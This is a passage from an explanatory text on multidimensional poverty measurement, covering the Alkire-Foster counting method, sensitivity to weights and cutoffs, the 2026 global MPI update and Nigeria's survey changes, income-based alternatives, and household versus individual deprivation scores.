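| Five of the six living-standards indicators | 0.278 (not poor) | 0.375 (poor) |

The change in weights swaps the two households but leaves the number of poor households the same.

In an early draft titled *Sensitivity Analyses in Poverty Measurement*, Alkire, Nogales Carvajal and two colleagues (2019) measured how common such changes are. They tried 231 sets of weights and regarded as plausible the 21 that gave every dimension between 25% and 50%. For each set, they divided the number of people poor under both the new and the equal weights by the number poor under at least one. If 20 people are poor under each set of weights, and 15 of them are poor under both, the overlap is 15/25, or 0.6.

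In most countries the overlap was above 0.65 for plausible weights, and often above 0.85. But it was 0.55 or less in about a tenth of the combinations of country and plausible weights. In India, the overlap was 0.70 under plausible weights that gave living standards 45%, mainly because many more people with poor living standards counted as poor. Weights made little difference in Niger, where nine people in ten were poor anyway. In Algeria and Thailand, where few people were poor, very unequal weights could identify almost entirely different people as poor.

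Dropping a single living-standards indicator often reduced the overlap to between 0.6 and 0.8, as much as a large change in the weights did. Critics of the index have focused on its weights, but the choice of indicators may deserve as much attention. The overlap is more informative than the stability of country rankings for comparing individuals, and it gives less reason for confidence.

### Asking people for poverty weights

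Deyshappriya and Feeny (2021), in *Weighting the Dimensions of the Multidimensional Poverty Index*, used a choice experiment with 670 Sri Lankans to estimate how they would weight the index. The participants' choices implied weights of 0.38 for health, 0.33 for education and 0.29 for living standards. These weights are well within the range considered plausible in the robustness tests, but a household deprived in all six living-standards indicators and nothing else would count as poor under equal weights and not under the Sri Lankan ones.

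People's answers also depend on what they think the weights are for. In *Eliciting, applying and exploring multidimensional welfare weights*, Esposito and Chiappero-Martinetti (2019) found that respondents in the Dominican Republic valued areas of life differently when asked about poverty than when asked about wellbeing. Weights based on what people think makes someone poor may therefore not show how much a change matters to someone who is not poor.

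Such answers can influence budgets. GiveWell, an American organisation that funds global health and development programmes, uses explicit "moral weights" to compare different kinds of benefit. The research organisation IDinsight has helped it consider the preferences of the people its grants serve, and IDinsight's *measuring peoples preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes the resulting weights as "imperfect and sensitive to framing". GiveWell directed $397 million to programmes in 2024, so a change in a survey's wording could move a lot of money from one kind of benefit to another.

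## Counting deprivations with the Alkire-Foster method

Once analysts have set the weights, they can add up each person's deprivations. They still have to decide how many deprivations make someone poor, and how to combine the results for thousands of people into one figure for a country. Alkire and the economist James Foster proposed a way to do both, which UNDP uses for the global MPI.

*Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster 2009) built on earlier studies that identified poor people by counting their deprivations. Mack and Lansley had counted Britons as poor if they had at least three of 26 deprivations, and a 2003 report on child poverty for UNICEF counted children with two or more as extremely poor. But nobody had set out the general method or worked out its properties.

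### From achievements to a score

The method starts with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each indicator. The entry *y*ᵢⱼ is person *i*'s achievement in indicator *j*, such as her years of schooling. As Alkire, Foster and colleagues, in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, point out, the data for all the indicators must cover the same people. An analyst can't take health from one survey and schooling from another. The analyst then goes through five steps:

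1. Choose a *deprivation cutoff* *z*ⱼ for each indicator, such as six years of schooling. A person is deprived in the indicator if *y*ᵢⱼ < *z*ⱼ. Let *g*ᵢⱼ be 1 if she is deprived and 0 if she is not.
2. Choose weights *w*ⱼ that add up to 1.
3. Add up the weights of the indicators in which she is deprived. The total is her *deprivation score*, *c*ᵢ = *w*₁*g*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*g*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*ₘ*g*ᵢₘ.
4. Choose a *poverty cutoff* *k*. She counts as poor if *c*ᵢ ≥ *k*.
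5. Replace the score of everyone who is not poor with 0. This step is *censoring*, and the result is the censored score *c*ᵢ(*k*).

Achievements above a deprivation cutoff make no difference. Twenty years of schooling earn no more credit than six, and do nothing to offset undernourishment.

The following example applies the global MPI's weights and its poverty cutoff of 1/3 to four people from different households. Nutrition, child mortality, years of schooling and school attendance each have a weight of 1/6. Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and assets each have a weight of 1/18.

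| Person | Deprived in | Score | Censored score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ivan | Cooking fuel, sanitation, housing | 1/6 | 0 |
| Lena | Nutrition, cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Omar | Nutrition, years of schooling, school attendance, cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Three figures describe the group:

- The *headcount ratio* *H* is the share of people who are poor. Lena and Omar are poor, so *H* = 2/4 = 0.5.
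- The *intensity* *A* is the average score of the poor. Here *A* = (1/3 + 2/3)/2 = 0.5.
- The *adjusted headcount ratio* *M*₀ is *H* × *A* = 0.25.

*M*₀ is also the average of the censored scores over all four people. It would be 1 if everybody were deprived in everything, so 0.25 means the poor have a quarter of all the weighted deprivations the group could have.

### Breaking the figure down by indicator

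Let *H*ⱼ be the share of the population who are both poor and deprived in indicator *j*. Then

*M*₀ = *w*₁*H*₁ + *w*₂*H*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*H*ₘ

and indicator *j* contributes *w*ⱼ*H*ⱼ/*M*₀ of the total.

| Indicator | Deprived | Poor and deprived | Contribution to *M*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Years of schooling | 25% | 25% | 17% |
| School attendance | 25% | 25% | 17% |
| Cooking fuel | 75% | 50% | 11% |
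| Sanitation | 75% | 50% | 11% |
| Drinking water | 50% | 50% | 11% |
| Housing | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Child mortality, electricity, assets | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Housing contributes nothing because Ivan, the only person with bad housing, is not poor. A housing ministry that relied on the last column would conclude that there was no housing problem.

The contributions also don't show how far *M*₀ would fall if somebody fixed a particular deprivation. Lena's lack of clean water accounts for 0.014 of the 0.25, but if she got clean water, *M*₀ would fall by 0.083, because her score would drop below the poverty cutoff and her other deprivations would no longer count. Alkire and Foster therefore say the breakdown is valid only after the analyst has identified the poor.

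### Union, intersection and the cutoffs between them

If the poverty cutoff is no higher than the smallest weight, anyone with at least one deprivation is poor, which is called the *union* rule. A cutoff of 1 gives the *intersection* rule, under which only people deprived in every indicator are poor. In the example, the union rule would make Ivan poor too, raising *H* to 0.75 and *M*₀ to 0.29. The intersection rule would make nobody poor, because even Omar is not deprived in every indicator.

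Alkire and Foster showed how much this matters using a 2000 survey of 19,752 Indonesian adults. They used household spending, body mass index and years of schooling as equally weighted indicators.

| Deprivations needed to count as poor | *H* | *M*₀ |
|---|---|---|
| One (union) | 57.7% | 0.280 |
| Two | 22.5% | 0.163 |
| Three (intersection) | 3.9% | 0.039 |

Few people defend the intersection rule, because it doesn't count someone as poor if she is healthy but deprived in every other dimension. The union rule has more defenders. Datt (2017) argues in *Distribution-sensitive multidimensional poverty measures with an application to India* that if the indicators are important enough to include, it makes little sense to ignore a person's deprivations, however severe, because she has too few of them. He adds that we could regard a minimum in every dimension as a human right. Alkire and Foster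 would use the union rule if each deprivation were a terrible abuse of human rights and the data were highly reliable.

They give two reasons for not using it generally. With many indicators, it may classify most of a population as poor, which doesn't help a government find the people who are worst off. A single deprivation may also reflect something other than poverty. Datt's examples are a self-made millionaire with little education and people who fast by choice.

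Datt finds neither reason compelling. He seems right about the first, since a government can help the people with the highest scores whatever cutoff it uses. The second is stronger because surveys contain mistakes as well as odd cases. If each of the MPI's ten indicators wrongly recorded a deprivation 3% of the time, and the errors were independent, 26% of people with no deprivations would count as poor under the union rule, compared with about 0.5% under a cutoff of 1/3.

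Between the extremes, the choice of cutoff is a value judgement about how much deprivation a society should tolerate. An analyst can also choose it for a practical purpose, such as identifying roughly the poorest tenth of the population or as many people as a budget can cover. Either way, it's worth checking whether a comparison still holds when the cutoff changes. *Conditions for the most robust multidimensional poverty comparisons using counting measures* (Yalonetzky, 2012) gives conditions under which one population has more poverty than another whatever parameter values the analyst chooses for the measure.

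### Measuring depth with *M*₁ and *M*₂

If the cutoff is six years of schooling, someone who left school after five years and someone who never went are equally deprived in *M*₀. Alkire and Foster offer two further measures that distinguish them. Both use the *normalised gap*, (*z*ⱼ − *y*ᵢⱼ)/*z*ⱼ, which is 1/6 for the first person and 1 for the second.

Let *G* be the weighted average gap across all the deprivations of poor people, and *S* the weighted average of the squared gaps. Then

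- *M*₁ = *H* × *A* × *G*
- *M*₂ = *H* × *A* × *S*

*M*₁ rises when a poor person's deprivation gets deeper. *M*₂ does too, and it rises more if the deprivation was already deep, because squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight.

In Indonesia, with a poverty cutoff of two deprivations, *G* was 0.44, so poor people had on average 56% of the deprivation cutoff in the dimensions where they were deprived. This gives an *M*₁ of 0.071. *S* was 0.31, compared with the 0.19 (0.44²) it would have been if every gap had been the same size, because some gaps were much larger than others. *M*₂ was 0.051.

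These two measures need *ratio-scale* data, which have a natural zero, as years of schooling do. Many indicators have no natural zero. Suppose a survey asks people to rate their health from 1 to 5, with a cutoff of 3. Someone who answers 1 has a gap of 2/3. If the survey numbers the same answers from 0 to 4, the cutoff becomes 2 and her answer becomes 0, so her gap rises to 1, though her health is the same. *M*₀ doesn't change, because she is below the cutoff under either numbering. Other indicators, such as whether a house has electricity, have only two possible answers, so they contain no information about depth.

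### Why governments use *M*₀

Alkire and Foster (2016), in *Dimensional and Distributional Contributions to Multidimensional Poverty*, attribute the growing use of *M*₀ largely to three properties. First, it is valid for *ordinal* data like the health ratings, where only the order of the answers matters. Second, it can be broken down by indicator. Third, it has *subgroup decomposability*, which means that the *M*₀ of a population is the average of the *M*₀ of its regions or ethnic groups, weighted by their size.

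Alkire and Foster's 2009 paper illustrates all three with a 2004 survey of 45,884 American adults. The deprivations were income below the poverty line, fair or poor health, no health insurance and no high school diploma. People counted as poor if they had at least two.

| Group | Share of sample | Income-poor | *H* | *M*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 19.8% | 23% | 39% | 0.229 |
| African American | 12.5% | 19% | 21% | 0.122 |
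| White | 63.6% | 7% | 9% | 0.050 |
| Other | 4.1% | 10% | 12% | 0.067 |

Hispanic and African American adults had fairly similar rates of income poverty, but *M*₀ was nearly twice as high among Hispanic adults because schooling and health insurance accounted for about two thirds of their *M*₀, and income for only 22%. The three largest groups ranked in the same order at every cutoff from one deprivation to four.

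*M*₀ also has *dimensional monotonicity*: it rises whenever a poor person becomes deprived in something new. If Omar lost his electricity, *H* would stay at 0.5 because he was already poor, but *A* would rise to 0.528 and *M*₀ to 0.264. A government that reported only *H* would show no progress when it reduced the deprivations of people who remain poor.

Alkire and Foster also link *M*₀ to the capability approach by adapting Pattanaik and Xu's axioms for counting options. They show that it can measure "unfreedom" if each indicator stands for an equally valuable functioning. The objection about the two sewer shifts applies less to counting deprivations, because someone has already chosen the indicators for their importance, but the data still record achievements rather than opportunities.

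### Inequality among the poor

Suppose the children in Omar's household start going to school and the children in Lena's household stop. Lena and Omar now each have a score of 1/2. *H*, *A* and *M*₀ are the same as before, although the deprivations used to fall much more heavily on Omar. Anyone who thinks the earlier situation was worse needs a different measure.

The simplest alternative is to square each censored score before averaging. This *squared count* is (1/9 + 4/9)/4 = 0.139 in the original situation and (1/4 + 1/4)/4 = 0.125 after the change. More generally, we can raise the scores to a power *γ*, though the data don't determine which value is right. With *γ* = 2, Omar originally counts four times as much as Lena, and with *γ* = 3, eight times as much.

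Squaring makes the measure sensitive to this kind of inequality, but Alkire and Foster proved in their 2016 paper that such sensitivity is effectively incompatible with the breakdown by indicator. In the breakdown, each indicator's contribution depends only on how many poor people are deprived in it. When school attendance improves in Omar's household and worsens in Lena's, that number stays the same for every indicator, so the contributions and their total can't change.

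They therefore recommend keeping *M*₀ as the main measure and reporting the squared count, or something similar, beside it. The squared count can still be divided among the indicators using the *Shapley value* from game theory, which is the amount an indicator adds to the total, averaged over every order in which the indicators could be added. According to Alkire and Foster's *The Role of Inequality in Poverty Measurement*, this method can give counterintuitive results for other measures. For the squared count, however, it reduces to a simple formula. Once we know who is poor, person *i*'s deprivation in indicator *j* contributes *w*ⱼ*c*ᵢ/*n*, where *n* is the size of the population, so each deprivation counts in proportion to the score of the person who has it. In the original example, the two schooling indicators make up 40% of the squared count but only 33% of *M*₀, because only Omar is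 deprived in them.

Datt thinks that adding a second measure is not enough, because with a poverty cutoff, measured poverty can fall after a change that almost everyone would call a step backwards. In his example, there are three people and four equally weighted indicators, and anyone with at least two deprivations is poor. The first person is deprived in all four indicators. The second is deprived in two and has at least as much of everything as the first. The third has no deprivations. The first person gives the second two thirds of what she has in one indicator, and the second is then no longer deprived in that indicator and no longer counted as poor.

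| Measure | Before | After, if two deprivations make someone poor | After, under the union rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M*₀ | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| *M*₁ | 0.300 | 0.225 | 0.308 |
| *M*₂ | 0.232 | 0.181 | 0.264 |

With a cutoff of two, all three measures fall even though the poorest person has become poorer. Under the union rule, *M*₁ and *M*₂ rise, as they should, but *M*₀ still falls because it doesn't measure how far below a deprivation cutoff anyone is. Avoiding the problem therefore requires both the union rule and data on depth.

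People can rarely give each other their health or schooling, but a government can shift its spending. If it moved teachers from a village where hardly anyone attends school to one where most people are just below the cutoffs, *M*₀ could fall in the same way. This is a good reason not to set a target for *M*₀ alone.

Datt also argues that each deprivation makes the others harder to escape. He cites evidence that programmes for the poorest people succeed when they address several problems at once. If he is right, two deprivations are more than twice as bad as one, and a measure that only adds up the weights understates how deprived people like Omar are.

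### Substitutes and complements

A second deprivation may do more or less harm than the first, depending on which two they are. Savings can *substitute* for income, so someone who lacks one can fall back on the other, and lacking both is especially bad. A refrigerator and electricity are *complements*, so someone without electricity loses little by having no refrigerator.

Before Alkire and Foster, some economists had built relationships like these into their measures. Bourguignon and Chakravarty (2003), in *The Measurement of Multidimensional Poverty*, objected to combining all of a person's attributes into an index and drawing one poverty line on it, since poverty would then still be one-dimensional. They compared each attribute with its own cutoff and used the union rule. With two equally weighted attributes and normalised gaps *g*₁ and *g*₂, a version of their measure gives a person's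 poverty as

*p* = (½*g*₁ᵝ + ½*g*₂ᵝ)^(*α*/*β*)

Comparing two situations shows what *α* and *β* do. In the first, one person completely lacks both attributes and another lacks neither. In the second, each person completely lacks one attribute.

| Parameters | Total poverty if one person lacks both | Total poverty if each lacks one |
|---|---|---|
| *α* = 2, *β* = 1 (substitutes) | 1 | 0.5 |
| *α* = 1, *β* = 1 (neutral) | 1 | 1 |
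| *α* = 1, *β* = 2 (complements) | 1 | 1.41 |

If two attributes are substitutes, poverty is worse when the deprivations fall on the same person, but if they are complements, it is worse when the deprivations are spread across people. For many pairs of indicators, such as nutrition and schooling, it isn't obvious which applies. An analyst who is unsure can't say which of two societies has more poverty if they differ only in how the deprivations are spread.

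In *Multidimensional poverty indices*, Tsui (2002) used axioms to derive several families of measures that are sensitive to how achievements are distributed. In a simple case, for each attribute in which a person is deprived, we divide the cutoff by her achievement. We then multiply the results and subtract 1. Someone with half the cutoff level of one attribute has a poverty score of 2 − 1 = 1, and someone with half the cutoff level of two attributes has a score of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. Deprivations therefore reinforce each other, much as Datt thinks they should. The formula fails if anyone has none of an attribute, because we would have to divide by zero.

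*M*₁ and *M*₂ are neutral, in that the effect of one gap doesn't depend on the size of the others. Alkire and Foster could have made them treat dimensions as substitutes or complements by raising each person's total to a power, but the same relationship would then apply to every pair of indicators and every person. They also knew of no standard procedure for finding out how far dimensions substitute for each other. They preferred a neutral measure, with separate research into how deprivations interact. This seems sensible while the evidence is so thin, although neutrality is itself an assumption about how they interact.

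*Multidimensional poverty measurement with individual preferences* (Decancq, Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2014) applies Fleurbaey's method of comparing people along a single line of bundles, using the line through the deprivation cutoffs. Suppose the cutoffs for health and schooling are both 4, and Ann and Ben each have 2 of health and 4 of schooling. Ann cares more about health and finds this as good as (2.5, 2.5), or 62.5% of the cutoffs. Ben cares more about schooling and finds it as good as (3.5, 3.5), or 87.5%. Ann is therefore poorer by this method, though counting deprivations would rank them equally.

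The method needs information about preferences that poverty surveys rarely collect, and it lets plenty of one thing make up for a severe lack of another. Ann, for example, would not count as poor with 6.5 of health and only 0.5 of schooling.

### When the simple count is enough

The case for *M*₀ is strongest when a government has yes-or-no survey data and wants to know where poverty is and what it consists of. Two districts of Lesotho, Butha-Buthe and Mohale's Hoek, have almost the same *M*₀. *Multidimensional Poverty in Least Developed Countries* (Alkire and Selden 2026) points out that undernutrition contributes much more in Butha-Buthe and a lack of schooling much more in Mohale's Hoek, so the districts need different programmes. Measures with exponents and cross-effects can't be split up so easily. Officials and citizens can also check a count by hand, which makes it easier to argue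 about the weights and cutoffs.

The case is weaker for comparing two individuals. *M*₀ was designed for populations, and censoring discards information that such a comparison needs. Hana and Ivan both have a censored score of 0, although Ivan has bad housing, poor sanitation and a smoky stove and Hana has none of these. Their uncensored scores, 0 and 1/6, rank them correctly. But even these scores record only which side of each cutoff a person is on, so if Ivan's roof collapsed, his score would not change.

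## What the global Multidimensional Poverty Index shows

The global MPI is the largest application of the counting method. UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), a research centre, have published it since 2010. Everyone in a household gets the same score.

The exact cutoffs come from *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025* (Alkire, Mishra and colleagues, 2025). The last column of the table is an interpretation that matches each indicator to the capability it best represents.

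| Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Anyone under 70 whom interviewers measured is undernourished | 1/6 | Being well nourished |
| Child mortality | A child under 18 died in the past five years | 1/6 | Surviving childhood |
| Years of schooling | No eligible member has completed six years | 1/6 | Reading, reasoning and being informed |
| School attendance | A school-aged child is not attending, up to the age for finishing class 8 | 1/6 | Getting an education |
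| Cooking fuel | It cooks with dung, crop waste, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 | Breathing clean air at home |
| Sanitation | It has no improved toilet, or shares one with other households | 1/18 | Avoiding disease, having privacy |
| Drinking water | Its source is unsafe, or at least 30 minutes away, round trip | 1/18 | Avoiding disease, having time for other things |
| Electricity | It has none | 1/18 | Reading and working after dark |
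| Housing | The floor, roof or walls are of inadequate materials | 1/18 | Being sheltered |
| Assets | It has no car or truck, and at most one of: radio, television, telephone, computer, animal cart, bicycle, motorbike, refrigerator | 1/18 | Getting about, keeping in touch |

Some indicators in the index only loosely match the capabilities they stand for. Nutrition and school attendance are functionings, but most of the living-standards indicators are resources. A household with a bicycle and a radio is not deprived in assets, even if nobody in it can ride the bicycle. The child mortality indicator is an even looser match, because it counts the surviving household members as deprived, although it was the child who died who lost the capability.

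The index omits several capabilities. A woman whose husband beats her and forbids her to work or vote can have a score of zero, because the index has no indicator for safety, work or political voice. It also has none for disability, so the man in Sen's original example would score zero if his household were otherwise comfortable. The main obstacle to adding them is data, since data on every indicator has to come from the same households and be available in about a hundred countries. A national index can include more. Colombia's covers long-term unemployment and informal work.

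### Results for 2026

In their update of 12 October 2026, UNDP and OPHI counted 1.2 billion poor people, or 18.9% of the 6.3 billion people in the 108 countries covered. More than half of the poor, 617 million, are children. About one child in three is poor, compared with one adult in seven. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 616 million people are poor, or 51.4% of the population.

The number of people the index counts as poor depends heavily on the poverty cutoff, which is a score of 1/3. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), 534 million people are in severe poverty, with scores of at least 1/2. Another 952 million are "vulnerable", with scores between 0.2 and 1/3. If the cutoff were 0.2, the index would count more than 2.1 billion people as poor.

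Many countries have reduced multidimensional poverty quickly. Of the 89 with data for more than one year, 33 have halved their MPI in less than 15 years. In Eswatini, the share of people who are poor fell from 38.7% to 8.0% over 15 years.

### Why the number of poor people rose

UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that the total was 51.5 million higher than in the previous update, on what it calls a like-for-like basis. UNDP's head, Alexander De Croo, called the rise "a wake-up call for the world". The rise has two parts, and neither simply counts the people who became poor during the year.

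The first part, 15.8 million, comes from 95 countries that had no new survey. OPHI estimates the number of poor people in a country by multiplying the poverty rate in the country's latest survey by a recent population figure, which it moves forward by a year in each update. Suppose a survey in 2018 found that 30% of a country's 100 million people were poor, and the population has since grown by 2% a year. Each update then adds at least 600,000 poor people, even if the true rate is falling fast. Alkire and colleagues acknowledge that holding the rate constant is a strong assumption, but argue that past changes in poverty don't justify any other assumption that would suit every country.

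The other 35.7 million is the net change in the 13 countries with new estimates. UNDP attributes it to changes in poverty rates, demographic shifts, and differences between the indicators covered by the old and new surveys. The rate and the number of poor people both fell in Egypt, Nepal and Tajikistan. In Angola and Zambia the rate fell, but the population grew so quickly that the number of poor people rose.

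Nigeria had by far the largest increase. allAfrica gives two estimates for 2024, one adjusted to match earlier surveys and one that uses the latest survey without those adjustments:

| Estimate for Nigeria | Share who are poor | Number of poor people |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, comparable indicators | 33.0% | 72.2 million |
| 2024, comparable indicators | 38.7% | 90.1 million |
| 2024, latest survey without adjustment | 48.7% | 113.3 million |

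The comparable figures show a real increase of 17.9 million in the number of people in multidimensional poverty. About 13 million of that comes from the higher poverty rate and 5 million from population growth. But the two estimates for 2024 differ by 23 million, which is more than the whole increase.

A likely reason is that different surveys weigh and measure different people. Most countries in the index rely on one of two international survey programmes. The Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys (MICS) usually measure only children under five, while the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) usually measure women aged 15 to 49 as well. Nigeria had a MICS in 2021 and a DHS in 2023–24. A household with an underweight mother and no small children would have counted as well nourished in the first and undernourished in the second.

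This difference could account for much of the global rise. If the previous update applied the 33% rate to Nigeria's 2023 population of about 228 million, it counted 75 million poor Nigerians. OPHI normally uses all the information in a country's latest survey for the global total, so the new figure would be 113 million. Nigeria alone would then have added about 38 million, slightly more than the net increase for all 13 countries, including 23 million from the change in indicators. Many of those 23 million people were probably poor in 2021 too, but the earlier survey missed them.

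Mahapatra's *Overarching development deficit* is therefore wrong to say that 51.5 million more people joined the poor in 2025. The update also doesn't show that poverty rates rose across the developing world, because 95 of the 108 countries had no new evidence about their rates. It does support two narrower conclusions: poverty became much worse in Nigeria between 2021 and 2024, and in some countries population growth is outpacing real reductions in the poverty rate. The absence of a rise in earlier totals calls for similar caution, because those totals also combined old surveys with new population figures.

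### Old surveys and missing indicators

The surveys in the 2025 edition ranged from 2013–14 to 2024. Alkire and colleagues report that 60 of the 109 countries, with 62% of the poor, had data from 2019–20 or later. The other 38% lived in countries whose data predated the COVID-19 pandemic. OPHI drops countries whose surveys are too old. In 2025 it removed six, including Ukraine and Nicaragua, whose latest surveys dated from 2012.

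The supply of new surveys is also less secure than it was. The DHS provided the data for 44 countries in the 2025 edition, and the United States government stopped funding the programme in January 2025.

Comparing countries is harder when a survey lacks an indicator, because OPHI then gives its weight to the others in the same dimension. Bangladesh's 2022 survey had no data on cooking fuel, so each of the other living-standards indicators counted for 1/15 instead of 1/18. That makes little difference, but losing a health indicator matters much more:

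- In Mexico's 2023 survey, the data on child mortality were unsuitable, so nutrition had the full weight of 1/3. One undernourished child under five was enough to make everyone in a household poor.
- Niger's 2021 survey had no data on nutrition, so child mortality had the full 1/3. A household that had lost a child counted as poor for that reason alone, while one in which everybody was undernourished got no score for it.

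The index counts a household as not deprived in an indicator if nobody who lives there is eligible for it. Where interviewers measure only children under five, it counts a hungry couple in their sixties who live by themselves as not deprived in nutrition.

OPHI publishes a separate series with harmonised indicators, which is better suited to judging whether a country's poverty has fallen over time. The main figures are reliable enough to show that Chad, where 84.2% of people are poor, is much worse off than Tuvalu, where 2.1% are. A gap of a few percentage points between two countries may reflect only differences in their surveys.

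### Poor people above the income line

A poverty measure based on capabilities would add little if it identified the same people as an income line. The World Bank's Multidimensional Poverty Measure offers a partial test. It counts everyone below the $3.00 line as poor, plus people above the line who have enough other deprivations, so the difference between its poverty rate and the income poverty rate is the share of people in the second group. The first two columns below come from Lara Ibarra and colleagues, and the third is calculated from the first two.

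| Region | Below $3.00 a day | Multidimensionally poor | Share of the multidimensionally poor who are above $3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 49.2% | 59.9% | 18% |
| South Asia | 5.3% | 16.4% | 68% |
| Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan | 12.6% | 14.9% | 15% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3.9% | 4.5% | 13% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.6% | 2.2% | 73% |
| All regions | 11.2% | 16.7% | 33% |

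A government in South Asia that used only the $3.00 line would miss two thirds of the people who are poor by this measure. Lara Ibarra and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to sanitation and schooling. In the region, 29.3% of people lack adequate sanitation and 13.4% live in households where no adult has finished primary school. Extra income may not fix either problem quickly, because a family can't buy a sewer system on its own, and adults who missed school decades ago remain deprived whatever they earn now.

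Part of the gap exists because the income line is so low. A higher line would include more of these people, but also some whose only deprivation is low income. The World Bank's figures can't show how many people are in that second group, because its measure counts them as poor even if they have no other deprivations.

Mexico's official measure does separate them. The government compares each person's income with a national poverty line and also checks for six social deprivations: in schooling, health care, social security, housing, basic household services and food. In 2022, the evaluation agency CONEVAL found the following:

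| | At least one deprivation | No deprivations |
|---|---|---|
| Income below the line | 36.3% | 7.2% |
| Income above the line | 29.4% | 27.1% |

About 45% of the people with a deprivation had incomes above the poverty line, and about 17% of those below the line had no deprivation. The first share is larger partly because people count as deprived if they have even one deprivation.

### Three ways to treat income

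The three measures treat income differently. The global MPI leaves it out. In the World Bank's measure, a low income is enough for someone to count as poor, but other deprivations can be enough too. Mexico counts people as poor only if they have both a low income and at least one deprivation, which gives the 36.3% in the table. Counting everyone with either would have given 72.9%.

Four imaginary households show how often the measures disagree, using the global MPI's standard weights and each measure's own income line:

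| Household | Global MPI | World Bank | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, no other deprivation | Not poor | Poor | Not poor |
| Low income, no electricity | Not poor | Poor | Poor |
| Adequate income, a child out of school, no adult who finished primary school | Poor | Poor | Not poor |
| Adequate income, one child undernourished, another who died recently | Poor | Not poor | Not poor |

The World Bank's measure has no health indicators, so it misses the last household. Including income among its indicators also makes it a less pure measure of capabilities, but income may stand in for things the other indicators leave out, such as being able to afford medicine or a bus fare.

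The April 2026 edition of the World Bank's measure also uses only surveys from within three years of 2023, so its figures are more current than many in the global MPI. But this rule helped reduce its coverage from 113 countries to 100, and it has no estimate for China. OPHI includes more developing countries by accepting older surveys.

Mexico's measure directly affects public spending. Under a 2013 reform, each state's share of any growth in a large federal fund for local infrastructure depends mainly on how many of its people are in extreme poverty and how many deprivations they have on average. Extreme poverty means an income too low to buy a basic diet, together with at least three of the six deprivations. A state where many people lack health care and social security but can afford to eat gains little from this part of the formula.

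## Household scores and individual deprivation

Like the global MPI, the World Bank's measure gives everyone in a household the same score. This is harmless when a house has no electricity, because nobody who lives there has any. But people who share a home can differ greatly in diet, schooling and health. For example, a woman who never went to school gets the same score as her husband, who did.

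### Two rules that err in opposite directions

Analysts need a rule to turn facts about several people into one score for their household. Klasen and Lahoti (2016), in *How Serious is the Neglect of Intra-Household Inequality in Multi-dimensional Poverty Indices?*, distinguish two. A *restrictive* rule judges a household by its worst-off member, and an *expansive* rule judges it by its best-off member. If *y*₁ to *y*ₘ are the members' achievements and *z* is the deprivation cutoff, the household is deprived

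- under the restrictive rule if min(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ) < *z*
- under the expansive rule if max(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ) < *z*

UNDP applies the restrictive rule to nutrition, so everyone in a household counts as deprived if one member is undernourished. It applies the expansive rule to years of schooling, so nobody counts as deprived if one member has completed six years. The World Bank also uses both rules. It counts a whole household as deprived in enrolment if one child is out of school, but as not deprived in attainment if one member has finished primary school.

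Wherever household members differ, the restrictive rule overstates how many people are deprived and the expansive rule understates it. The errors partly cancel out in a national total but can be large for particular people.

Rashid and Salma are a hypothetical couple with two children, Imran, 13, and Noor, 9. They cook with wood, and their home has a mud floor and no toilet. These three shared deprivations add up to 1/6 in the global MPI. For simplicity, the example leaves out school attendance and gives years of schooling the full education weight of 1/3, as Klasen and Lahoti did in one version of their index.

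| Person | Nutrition | Schooling | Own score | Household score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashid | Well nourished | Eight years | 1/6 (not poor) | 1/3 (poor) |
| Salma | Well nourished | None | 1/2 (poor) | 1/3 (poor) |
| Imran | Well nourished | Seven years | 1/6 (not poor) | 1/3 (poor) |
| Noor | Undernourished | On track for her age | 1/3 (poor) | 1/3 (poor) |

The household score comes from the shared deprivations and Noor's undernourishment. Rashid and Imran count as poor because Noor is undernourished, while the score omits Salma's lack of schooling because Rashid went to school. If Noor reached a healthy weight, the household score would fall to 1/6 and nobody in the family would count as poor, even though Salma's own score would still be 1/2.

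### Poor people in households that are not poor

In *Moving from the Household to the Individual*, Vijaya, Lahoti and Swaminathan (2013) estimated how common people like Salma are. They used a 2010 survey from the Indian state of Karnataka that recorded which household members owned the land and home. They scored 11,092 adults in 3,400 households on deprivation in education, living standards, property and empowerment, weighted equally. Empowerment meant a woman's freedom to travel alone to places such as the market or a clinic, and to decide to seek health care. They counted anyone who scored at least 0.3 as poor.

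| Share of adults who are poor | All | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household scores | 22% | 22% | 21% |
| Individual scores | 49% | 68% | 30% |
| Individual scores without empowerment | 56% | 65% | 47% |

About 65% of the adults who were poor by their own scores lived in households that were not classed as poor. A programme that selected beneficiaries by household score would have missed them.

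The first two rows differ in their indicators and weights as well as in the unit. The individual version gave a person's own schooling a weight of 1/4, while the household version gave adult schooling a weight of 1/8. The individual version also added personal ownership of land or a home, which 84% of women and 56% of men lacked. A woman who had neither finished primary school nor owned property therefore scored at least 0.375 and counted as poor, whatever her other circumstances. These choices account for some of the increase from 22% to 49%.

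The difference between women and men is more robust. Vijaya and colleagues assumed that no man faced restrictions on his movements, because field tests had suggested such questions were not relevant to men. This widened the gap, but a gap of 18 points remains without it (last row of the table). The survey had no data on health, so they could not tell whether women were also less healthy.

Poor women in non-poor households also have different problems from poor women in poor ones. Lack of schooling made up 36% of their measured poverty, compared with 24% for poor women in poor households. More money for the household would not necessarily help them, and they could lose bargaining power if the new assets belonged to their husbands.

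Klasen and Lahoti made a fairer comparison by building a household index and an individual index with the same indicators and weights. They used data from a 2012 survey of 42,152 households across India.

| | Household scores | Individual scores |
|---|---|---|
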